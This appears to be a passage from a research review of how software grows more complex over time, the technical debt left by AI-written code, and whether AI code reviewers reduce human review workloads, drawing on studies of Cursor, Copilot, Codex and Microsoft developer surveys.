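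In an earlier study, published in 2009, the same group (Xie and colleagues) examined seven of the nine programs, with 653 releases over a combined 69 years. They found support for the laws of change, growth, complexity and self-regulation. They took self-regulation to mean that a program's growth includes occasional small reductions in size.

The two studies differed mainly in their standard of proof. In 2009 the group relied on the rising totals. It had found little deliberate tidying, so it attributed the fall in links per possible pair to growth in size. In the later study, it applied a formal test to each measure in each program and looked for laws that held throughout. The law of self-regulation did not meet this standard because Vsftpd had never lost a module between releases and Quagga had never lost a function, though both programs had also been in the 2009 study.

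For links, the 2009 interpretation seems better, because the number of possible pairs of modules grows so fast that dividing by it can hide a real increase. Suppose BIND doubled to 436 modules and the average module went from 12 links to 18. A reviewer would have 50% more links to consider for each module, yet the share of possible pairs that are linked would fall from 5.7% to 4.2%.

Suh and Neamtiu divided the number of paths by lines of code instead. Paths per line rose in six of the same seven programs, while paths per possible pair rose in only two. Lines are probably the fairer comparison, since a reviewer encounters the extra paths while reading the code. More encouragingly, links per possible pair fell in five of the seven programs, and calls per function fell in most, partly because developers broke large functions into smaller ones.

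Developers rarely did the work that the law calls for. Apart from a few releases in which developers rewrote whole subsystems, Suh and Neamtiu found that programmers seemed to reduce complexity only by accident, while doing something else. One exception was the BIND release that shrank so much. Its developers replaced an 18,516-line configuration reader with one of 6,287 lines, and the whole program lost 15 modules and 124 links. Yet the share of possible module pairs that were linked rose slightly, from 5.7% to 5.9%, so by that measure the clean-up made BIND more complex.

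Results for web applications were better. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou found that paths per line fell in 12 of their 30 applications, rose in 6 and showed no clear trend in the other 12. They suggest that PHP's productivity and the use of reliable shared frameworks might explain this, but say they have no hard evidence. Their choice of applications may also have improved the results, because they picked the large ones partly on developers' advice about which were important and well made, and well-run projects are the most likely to tidy their code.

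They list five earlier studies as reaching a conclusion on the law, two of which confirmed it. One was the 2009 study, whose result the same group later withdrew, and the other covered only two programs.

Herraiz and colleagues conclude that the laws of continuing change and continuing growth seem to hold, and that many studies of open-source software contradict the law of increasing complexity. They find the evidence on the remaining laws too mixed to support a conclusion. They add that later changes do not appear to be harder to make than earlier ones.

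The evidence doesn't fully support that last point. Many of the studies they reviewed measured only size and treated accelerating growth as a sign that complexity was not holding developers back. But a project can also grow faster because more people join it, even if each change takes them longer. Suh and Neamtiu suggest that growing teams could plausibly explain how their programs kept going despite rising complexity. Effort per developer might then stay level while total effort rises. Neither they nor Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou timed how long people took to understand or check a change, which matters most for the oversight burden.

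Commercial software may also age differently. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis by Pirzada that compared research, academic and commercial versions of the Unix operating system. Only the commercial version slowed down as Lehman predicted, and Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration. But a comparison that Neamtiu and colleagues cite found that three commercial programs were less complex than three open-source ones, though they had more defects.

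*The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025) is a little unfair in mocking the field for having "eight laws from studying one system" and no new ones since. Lehman's later research project tested the laws on other industrial software and reported support for seven of them, but it lacked data on the law of increasing complexity.

### Quality

The law of declining quality has even less support. Neamtiu and colleagues found no significant rise in known defects per release in the nine programs, and defects per line of code fell. These counts are only a rough guide to quality because they depend on users finding and reporting problems, but they don't suggest that programs inevitably become less reliable as they age.

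The PHP results were inconclusive. The number of code submissions that dealt with bugs rose in five applications and fell in three. It rose in WordPress and Drupal even as their code became simpler on average, with fewer paths per line. The programs may have had more users, more features or more people looking for bugs.

### When boundaries fail

Modular design works only if changing one part doesn't affect the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a group of Google engineers warned that machine learning makes this harder to achieve. They argued that machine learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain.

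A machine-learning model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others. Suppose a bank's model predicts which loans will go bad from customers' income, age and payment history. If the bank changes how it records income and retrains the model, the weights on age and payment history may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model may also learn to allow for a badly calibrated input. If another team then fixes that input, the model's predictions may suddenly get worse, even though a reviewer who read only the fix would have had good reason to approve it.

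Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. For example, a bank's marketing team might find the loan model's predictions in a shared file and use them to choose who receives offers. When the loan team improves its model, the offers change too, and no reviewer on the loan team knows to check them. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access so that other teams have to ask first.

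They also warn about glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose software package. They estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. A team that checked only the model would miss nearly all the code. Glue code also ties a system to one package, because replacing the package means rewriting the code around it. A team can limit this by using modular design to put the package behind a standard interface.

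Old code that nobody removes is another danger. The paper gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The paper draws on its authors' experience and does not measure how common any of these problems are or how many hours they take up. It is useful for oversight mainly because it shows how counting visible links can miss connections that run through data.

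### What to expect as software ages

Software that people use will probably keep growing. If the number of changes grows with it, a team will have more to review even if each change takes no longer than before. Changes don't inevitably get harder. Whether they do seems to depend on how well developers separate the parts of a program and how much time they spend tidying the code.

These tests of Lehman's laws all date from 2015 or earlier, before AI wrote much code. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) warns that AI-written code may add unnecessary complexity. But AI could also do more of the tidying that developers have tended to neglect, if someone asks for it and the result is properly checked.

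## Does AI-written code leave more to check and maintain?

AI can add to the work of checking and maintaining software by producing more code, or by producing code that takes more effort per line to check, fix and change. Better models and stricter instructions might solve the second problem, but more code would still mean more work even if every line were as good as a careful developer's. Studies of real projects have found signs of both problems, and volume seems to explain more of the extra technical debt.

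### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once and run commands. *Speed at the Cost of Quality?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same period. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects but from 100 to 115 in the others, the method would attribute only the increase from 115 to 150, or 30%, to Cursor.

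In the first month, adopters added nearly four times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor (the paper's introduction gives a range of 3 to 5 times). The gain fell to 48% in the second month, and there was no significant gain after that. Over the whole period, adopters added about 29% more lines.

The effects on quality lasted longer. To measure them, He and colleagues ran SonarQube, a program that reads code without running it and warns about likely problems, such as unused variables or passwords written into the code. Warnings rose by about 30% and complexity by about 41%, and both stayed up. Complexity is a total for the whole project, based on how hard its code is to follow.

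In a sample of the warnings, most of the increase came from style and tidiness problems, such as names that break a language's conventions. New security warnings also rose, from 1.8 to 3.8 a month per project, though this simple before-and-after count can't show that Cursor caused the rise.

The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25% instead of 41%. The 25% figure matches none of the paper's complexity estimates and may be left over from an earlier draft. A bigger uncertainty is that the results depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried three methods and reported the results in an appendix, where the main figures differ slightly from those above.

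| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method | +83% | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimates for each month's adopters | +54% | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

All three methods show that Cursor increased the amount of code, but the third shows no rise in debt. He and colleagues suggest that this method may be too weak to detect one because it splits the adopters into small groups. It also doesn't adjust for how the projects changed after adoption.

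Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the third method's 95% interval for complexity doesn't overlap the main method's. Based on the published standard errors, the third method's interval runs from a 23% fall to a 20% rise, and the main method's from a 27% rise to a 57% rise. He and colleagues give reasons to prefer their main method but advise caution about the quality results.

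### Why the speed-up faded

He and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain why the speed-up faded. Faster writing makes a codebase larger, a larger codebase has more warnings and complexity, and both slow down later work. They tested this with a second model that followed the same projects from month to month. After adjusting for codebase size, they found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. Most of the extra warnings and complexity therefore came with the extra code, and a project that grew as fast without Cursor might have ended up with nearly as much of both.

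The loop explains only part of the slowdown. In the second model, a 1% rise in complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 0.7%, so a 41% rise would cut them by about 22%. But Cursor itself raises output by an estimated 184% in the same model, so the projects should still have been adding more than twice as much code as before. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to rise by about 330%, or warnings by about 490%, which He and colleagues consider unlikely.

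The researchers think developers may also have tried Cursor with enthusiasm, then stopped using it out of frustration. They couldn't test this because they dated each project's adoption from when a Cursor configuration file appeared in its public records. The file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not how many of the project's developers used it or whether anyone still did three months later.

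The marker also misses developers who use Cursor without sharing such a file, so some comparison projects may have used it too, and many probably used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. All of this would tend to make Cursor's effects look smaller than they were. Consistent with that, the effects were stronger in projects that kept editing the file.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to companies in 2026. The typical project had three contributors, so many probably had little formal review. Volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, while an employer can require staff to keep using it. The last projects to adopt Cursor did so in March 2025, a month after the agent became its default mode, and models have improved a great deal since. The growth in Anthropic's output per engineer does not appear to fade after two months.

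### Who does the extra work

When a tool helps some people write more, other people may have to do the extra checking. GitHub previewed its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021 with a limited group that probably included many Microsoft employees. The preview officially supported five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, over the year before and the year after the release.

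The projects in supported languages added 18% more lines of code and received 4% more pull requests. With the number of pull requests held constant, rework rose by 2.4%. Xu and colleagues measured rework by counting the commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it, for example because a reviewer had asked for changes. The increase is small, and stricter reviewing, rather than worse code, could explain it.

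The division of labour changed much more. The least active quarter of contributors made 44% more commits and submitted 18% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Projects usually trust core contributors to decide which changes to accept, and can't quickly find more of them.

Xu and colleagues calculate that each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as long as 164 commits, so the extra reviewing probably explains only part of the drop. The rise in reviews is also less certain than the fall in commits, because it was significant only at the 10% level in a direct comparison between core contributors and everyone else.

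The study also has no record of who used Copilot and infers it from the programming language. Any other change that year that affected Python programmers but not Java programmers would look like an effect of Copilot. The Copilot preview was much weaker than today's agents, so the study is better evidence about who takes on the extra work than about how much of it there is now.

### How long the problems last

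A configuration file or a programming language shows at most that a project probably used AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identified individual AI-written commits from traces that coding tools leave in a project's records, such as a bot's account name or a line that credits the tool as co-author. The dataset has about 302,600 commits by five assistants in 6,299 projects. Two of the researchers checked 99 of these commits by hand and found that all were labelled correctly. But the method misses AI-written code that left no trace, and some of the labelled commits may include human edits.

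Liu and colleagues ran analysis tools on the code just before and after each commit and counted the new problems on the changed lines. They found 484,366 problems, all in 9% of the commits, an average of about 17 for each of those commits. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about one in seven of the problems was a false alarm.

About 89% of the problems were code smells, which make code harder to understand or change but may not cause a failure. For example, some code caught every error and ignored it, which makes faults harder to find later. About 6% were correctness problems, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, and 5% were security problems.

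The same commits also removed code smells, slightly more than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. The assistants seem to have been better at tidying up than at changes that require understanding what the program does.

About 23% of the problems that AI introduced were still in the latest version of the code. The share was nearly the same for problems less than three months old (21%) as for those more than nine months old (23%). If developers were steadily working through a backlog, far fewer of the old problems should have been left, so they seem to fix most problems fairly soon or not at all. However, the older problems also came from older tools. Some problems disappeared only because someone deleted or rewrote the file.

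None of this shows that people would have left less debt. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the AI-written commits with human-written ones, because they couldn't be sure which commits were free of AI. They cite earlier research in which smells in human-written code also lasted a long time. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a comparison that found 63% more smells in AI-generated code than in human code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a plan for a large comparison of agents' fixes with people's, but has no results yet.

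### Building on an agent's code

Teams want to know whether the next change will be harder to make, and warnings and complexity scores measure this only indirectly. Two experiments from 2026 tested it more directly by having an AI agent change code that either people or an agent had written.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent a follow-on task on either the rewrite or the human original. They tested four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task set, agents completed fewer follow-on tasks when they built on agent-written code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points. In three combinations, agents did better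 on the agent-written code.

Standard measures such as complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. For example, a function that used to reject an empty date might now accept it and return nothing. It could pass every existing test and still break a later feature that relies on the rejection. If such differences are a large part of the problem, He and colleagues' measures would miss much of it, and a human reviewer easily could too.

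Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

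In two-thirds of those cases, however, the agent's earlier work already failed tests for earlier changes. Pan and colleagues then looked only at cases where that work passed all of those tests and had not already completed the next task by accident. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on developers' code, a difference within the margin of error. On this evidence, agents' debt consists mainly of things they have broken, and their working code is no harder for another agent to build on than a developer's.

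The two results are hard to reconcile, because Patel and colleagues also excluded code that failed its tests. Pan and colleagues' tests may have covered more of what the next change relied on. Their projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and an awkward design probably causes more problems in a large system. Neither experiment measured how long people took to understand or change the code, so people might still find agents' working code harder to maintain.

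If Pan and colleagues are right, a team could prevent most of this debt by testing everything the software is supposed to do and refusing any change that fails. But the agents in their experiment never saw the tests they failed. Those tests stood for requirements that a project may never have written down, and someone has to write them down before a machine can enforce them. Catching failures early also helps. When agents started from code that failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of their changes ended with every test passing, perhaps because nobody had asked them to repair the old faults.

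### Paying debt back

AI could also make technical debt much easier to reduce, by doing the tidying that developers have tended to neglect. A clean-up is easier to check than a new feature because it should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the existing tests still apply.

The most ambitious example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to convert its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. Bun's developers kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a full year to do the conversion by hand. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a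 model that had not yet been released to the public.

The port added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours to read them, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's test suite, which makes about a million separate checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test the old and new versions in the same way.

Two AI reviewers also checked each AI writer's work. They saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that released memory while another part of the program still needed it. The code had compiled and looked plausible.

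Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and read the resulting guide himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The amount of human work therefore depended more on how many kinds of mistakes the agents made than on how many lines they wrote.

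Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June 17, 2026. Willison (2026), a developer and blogger, quotes Sumner saying that "barely anyone noticed", and found signs of the new version in his own copy of the tool. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use. But Sumner wrote this only three weeks after the release, and some memory faults appear only under rare conditions.

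The port also created some cleanup work. Sumner asked for a close translation so that his team would still recognise the code. He plans to make the code more like normal Rust later and to reduce its use of "unsafe" code, in which the compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

Bun was unusually well suited to this approach, because the old program showed what the new one should do and thorough tests already existed. Agents may also need an expert to point them at the deeper problems. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* cites a study in which agents' own attempts to improve code structure were mostly superficial, such as changes to annotations. Many old systems have few tests and nobody left who understands them well. These systems have the most technical debt, but their owners would need to work out what the software should do before they could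 safely let an agent rewrite it.

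## Does AI code review lighten the load on human reviewers?

At many companies and open-source projects, an AI reviewer now reads each code change before a person decides what to do with it. Most developers who work this way think it makes their reviews better and quicker. But two studies from November 2026, one of GitHub projects and one of Microsoft developers, found no sign that it reduces the total amount of reviewing people do.

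### How an AI reviewer fits in

A pull request with an AI reviewer typically goes through these steps:

1. The author, who may be a person or an agent, writes the change. Some authors also run an AI review at this stage, before anyone else sees the code.
2. The author opens the pull request, and automatic tests run.
3. The AI reviewer reads the changed lines, and often the code around them. Within minutes it posts a summary and comments on particular lines.
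4. The author fixes, answers or ignores each comment. A new version may go back to step 2.
5. A human reviewer reads the change and the comments, and may ask for more work.
6. A person with authority over the code merges the change or rejects it.

The AI reviewer does not replace any human reviewers in this arrangement. It saves time only if the human reviewer has fewer faults to find or feels able to read less closely. It also adds work, because someone has to read its comments and judge whether they are right.

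Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example of what a reviewer needs to know. Part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends messages that other programs listen for. If a programmer gives one of these messages a tidier name, the new code compiles, but the other programs stop receiving the message. An experienced colleague might remember why the old name has to stay, but a newcomer or an agent probably wouldn't know.

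Teams can write this kind of knowledge into a file of rules for the AI reviewer. In OpenAI's tests, Codex found 98% of the problems it was meant to find when it had such rules, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. But OpenAI designed the tests, and in real projects someone has to write and update the rules. Srikanth calls Codex "an additional reviewer" and says required approvals still apply.

### When a comment is worth reading

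Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI decided which problems its reviewer should mention. They wanted comments that score highly on this formula:

value = (chance the comment is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 80% of an AI reviewer's comments are correct, and each correct one saves an hour of later repairs. Checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The average comment then saves 48 − 10 − 4, or 34 minutes. If the comments are about spelling and save only two minutes each, the average comment takes up about 12 minutes more than it saves. OpenAI therefore trained its reviewer to raise fewer issues and accepted that it would miss some real ones.

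An AI review comment often takes up one person's time to save someone else's. The code's author or reviewer might take 10 minutes to check a comment today, which saves an engineer on night duty an hour of repairs three months later. A comment can therefore be worth having and still make the review longer. Checking can also take much more than 10 minutes. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described several comments that seemed wrong at first and turned out to be right only after an hour's investigation.

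### Reviewing every change at OpenAI

By late 2025, OpenAI's model was reviewing every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. On pull requests written entirely by Codex, the reviewing model commented on 36%, and 46% of those comments led to a change. Someone still had to read the roughly half of comments that led to no change. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but they give no figures.

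The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could miss its own mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the AI reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Those tests included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so they can't reveal bugs that both people and the model miss. Trębacz said that some staff had begun to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe.

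Meanwhile, the number of changes has grown quickly. Srikanth writes that OpenAI's weekly pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI said at an event for engineers that engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests, though those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. The online publication Every reports that one infrastructure team's pull requests rose five- to tenfold in a year. The team's head, Emma Tang, told the publication, "We use 'deluge' a lot." Some of the code comes from staff outside engineering who can't fix it when it breaks, so her team has to take it over.

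According to Every, Codex reviews each pull request on another OpenAI team, and then people look at all of them, paying most attention to the large or risky ones. Neither Trębacz and colleagues nor Srikanth reports how many hours people spend on review, so we can't tell whether reviews have become short enough to make up for the extra volume.

### Copilot Reviewer on GitHub

The Tilburg University researchers who found that Copilot shifted work onto core contributors have since studied Copilot Reviewer, the AI reviewer that GitHub released to the public in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) uses difference-in-differences, as their earlier work did, to compare 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. The study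 covers two years and about 975,000 pull requests.

After Copilot's adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, which works out to roughly a quarter more comments in total. Copilot may have written some of the extra comments, but someone still has to read them.

Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level. They also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and a third fewer files. Pull requests from bots (accounts run by programs) kept rising. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors at first welcomed the quick feedback, then handed more of their work to automated accounts. If so, faster review led to more submissions, which is a form of rebound.

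Other explanations are possible because maintainers chose whether and when to adopt the tool. A maintainer might switch it on because a busy period is starting. Xu and colleagues also date adoption from Copilot's first review of a maintainer's pull request, which can happen only in a month when there is something to review. The month of adoption will therefore tend to be busier than average even if Copilot has no effect. They leave out that first pull request to reduce this problem, but that might not remove it when several arrive together. In either case, we would expect an early spike followed by a return to normal.

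The rise in bot submissions is also weak evidence about AI agents, because most of the submissions came from rule-based bots, such as programs that propose an update whenever a library the project uses has a new version. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents. When a developer submits AI-written code under their own name, the study counts it as human. A maintainer who is modernising a project might well set up an AI reviewer and automatic updates at about the same time, without one causing the other.

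The results on speed were mixed. At any given moment, a human-submitted change that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to merge than a change it had not reviewed, while a bot-submitted change it had reviewed was 21.5% less likely to merge. But Xu and colleagues compared both groups with all the changes that Copilot had not reviewed, most of which probably came from people. The lower figure for bots may therefore only reflect that their changes take longer to merge, whoever reviews them.

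Once the researchers accounted for the size of each change, Copilot's speed advantage was larger, at about 16% for a change of average size. The advantage shrank as changes grew, which they take as a sign that large changes still need a lot of human attention. But it shrank very gradually, and they estimate that it would disappear only for changes more than a hundred times the average size.

One of the paper's robustness checks, which allows for maintainers who switch the tool on and off, contains an error. The increases in both human and bot submissions are marked as significant at the 1% level. But the human estimate is 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234, which is not significant even at the 10% level, and the bot estimate is 0.233 with a standard error of 0.102, which is significant only at the 5% level. Either the standard errors or the significance marks must be wrong.

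Even if the main estimates are right, the extra work was small for most maintainers. The study's monthly average, taken on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to about 1.4 pull requests, and the estimated effect would add about a quarter of a pull request. A few maintainers handle far more. The study also counted pull requests and comments, not hours, so maintainers could have spent less time on each. It is reasonable evidence that adopting an AI reviewer was not associated with fewer pull requests and comments, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer caused an increase.

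### What developers at Microsoft report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. They do not name the company they studied, but it is evidently Microsoft, where most of the researchers work.

Among respondents who were asked, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. But 56% of those asked about workload said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

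Different people, assigned almost entirely at random, answered the two sets of questions, so the survey can't show directly whether those who review faster are also falling behind. But if both figures hold for the whole group, at least 24% of developers must be both reviewing faster and finding it harder to keep up, because 68% and 56% add up to 124%.

The table shows how often respondents met certain problems compared with the time before AI-assisted writing.

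| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement, perhaps because AI makes it easy to write a description. The other rows help explain how a tool that speeds up review could leave human reviewers further behind. Reviewers have more to read and less help from the author in understanding it.

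Newman and colleagues also found that people who used AI for review, or saw more AI comments, had no less trouble keeping up. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble. The researchers think this is probably because people turn to AI when their review load is heavy. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

This doesn't show that AI review fails to lighten the load. About 82% of respondents had used it themselves and only 1% had no experience of it, so there were few people to compare them with. Developers who never use it also benefit when an AI reviewer has already caught a colleague's mistakes. Without AI review, everyone might be much further behind. To find out, a company would have to give the tool to only some of its teams and compare how long each team spends on review.

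### From lines to intent

In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI now catches many small faults, so they can think about the larger design. Others had little choice because there was too much code to read line by line.

Some of this higher-level work used to happen before code was submitted. About 44% of respondents said that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code, while 20% disagreed. When an agent can build a working version in an afternoon, the author may not bother to ask first, and the reviewer then has to judge the idea and the code together. Most respondents (56%) said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

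This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, and may explain why 56% said review was more mentally draining than before, while only 24% disagreed. In addition, 62% said review felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author.

AI comments also take up attention. In the survey, 89% of respondents checked whether the AI comments they saw on a pull request were valid or relevant. More than half said the comments missed important issues, or were too long or complicated, at least half the time. Reviewers who want to catch missed issues still have to read the code, which limits how much time AI review can save.

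### Moving work back to authors

Newman and colleagues asked which changes to how teams work had helped most. Respondents chose up to two strategies that they had used or seen others use. These were some of the more popular choices.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
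| Authors explain the intent behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down what people know about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review, for example by passing tests | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |

A review before submission also ranked first in a separate question about AI tools. It moves work to the author but can also reduce the total. An author who finds a mistake before submitting only has to fix it, whereas a mistake found by the reviewer also requires a comment, a reply, a new version and a second reading of the code.

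Few respondents had seen limits on pull request size, but about three in five of those who had seen them ranked them in their top two. Limits also fit the complaint about large pull requests. However, a developer can meet a limit by splitting one change into five pull requests that make sense only together, so the reviewer may still have to understand the whole change.

When respondents ranked ways of managing their own attention, the top choices were being selective about what to look at within a change, allowing more time for review, and covering a smaller part of the code. The differences between these were too small to say which was best. Being selective and covering less code lighten the reviewer's load by leaving something out, so they may also reduce the share of code that gets checked.

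These rankings measure what people found helpful, which may differ from what reduced their hours or caught more bugs. Only 9% of the people emailed gave usable responses, and those with strong views about review may have been more likely to answer. People who review a lot of code may also have a different experience. Several interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments or that the same mistakes kept coming back, but survey respondents on average said both problems had become less common.

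### What reviewers want from authors

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) is a survey of what reviewers expect from people who submit AI-written code, with valid responses from 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these respondents, 77.8% had seen the number of pull requests needing review increase since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

The researchers asked how willing people would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests, first for human-written code and then for AI-written code. People were less willing to accept AI-written code for all eight kinds of change. The share who were likely to accept fell from 86% to 74% for simple clean-ups, and from 52% to 20% for restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged.

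That last drop matters because AI could reduce technical debt by restructuring code, but these reviewers don't trust the existing tests to catch everything that restructuring might break. Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests they may be right.

The real gap may be smaller than the measured one, because the question about AI-written code always came second and, unlike the first question, mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. They also recruited participants through public code projects and LinkedIn, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

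Many reviewers set conditions before they start reading. About two-thirds wanted AI-written changes to pass their tests first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague AI-written description, which 65% chose. Only 19% applied the same entry criteria to everyone's code.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when an author leaves out the reasons for a change, the evidence that it works, or who will maintain it. An AI reviewer can supply some of the evidence, for example by running the code. But it can't tell the reviewer what the author wanted if the author never decided, and it can't commit to being available to fix the code when it breaks.

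### How reviews can get faster while the load grows

Developers who say that AI has made review faster may mean that changes merge sooner or that reviewing takes less of their time. The time from opening a pull request to merging it is mostly waiting. If an AI reviewer comments within minutes and the author fixes everything before a colleague looks, the change might merge in an hour instead of a day, even though the colleague still spends the same 20 minutes reviewing it. Xu and colleagues measured the time from opening to merging, not the time people spent reading.

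The opposite can also happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written pull requests, cites research in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but added comments and did not shorten the wait. Even when people spend less time on each change, their total review time can rise if the number of changes grows enough, as it did for the hypothetical team that reviewed everything.

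In June 2025, the technical chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

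AI review went from covering about 19% of the company's pull requests to 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. But there were now 310 pull requests for every 100 before. People reviewed about 211 of those 310, up from 89 of the original 100, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

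People were therefore doing more reviewing in total but covering a smaller share of the changes. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. These counts suggest that most of the extra load went into approvals that took less effort. They don't prove that reviews became careless, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

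Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed within two weeks by bug fixes than by new features. The researchers warn that these measures can miss security flaws, outages and slower decline. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from a first human review to merging, even after the researchers adjusted for size and author. AI review may well have kept the company running, since people could not have reviewed 310 changes as thoroughly as they had reviewed 100. But the share of changes checked depends on how good the AI reviewer was, which the study did not measure.

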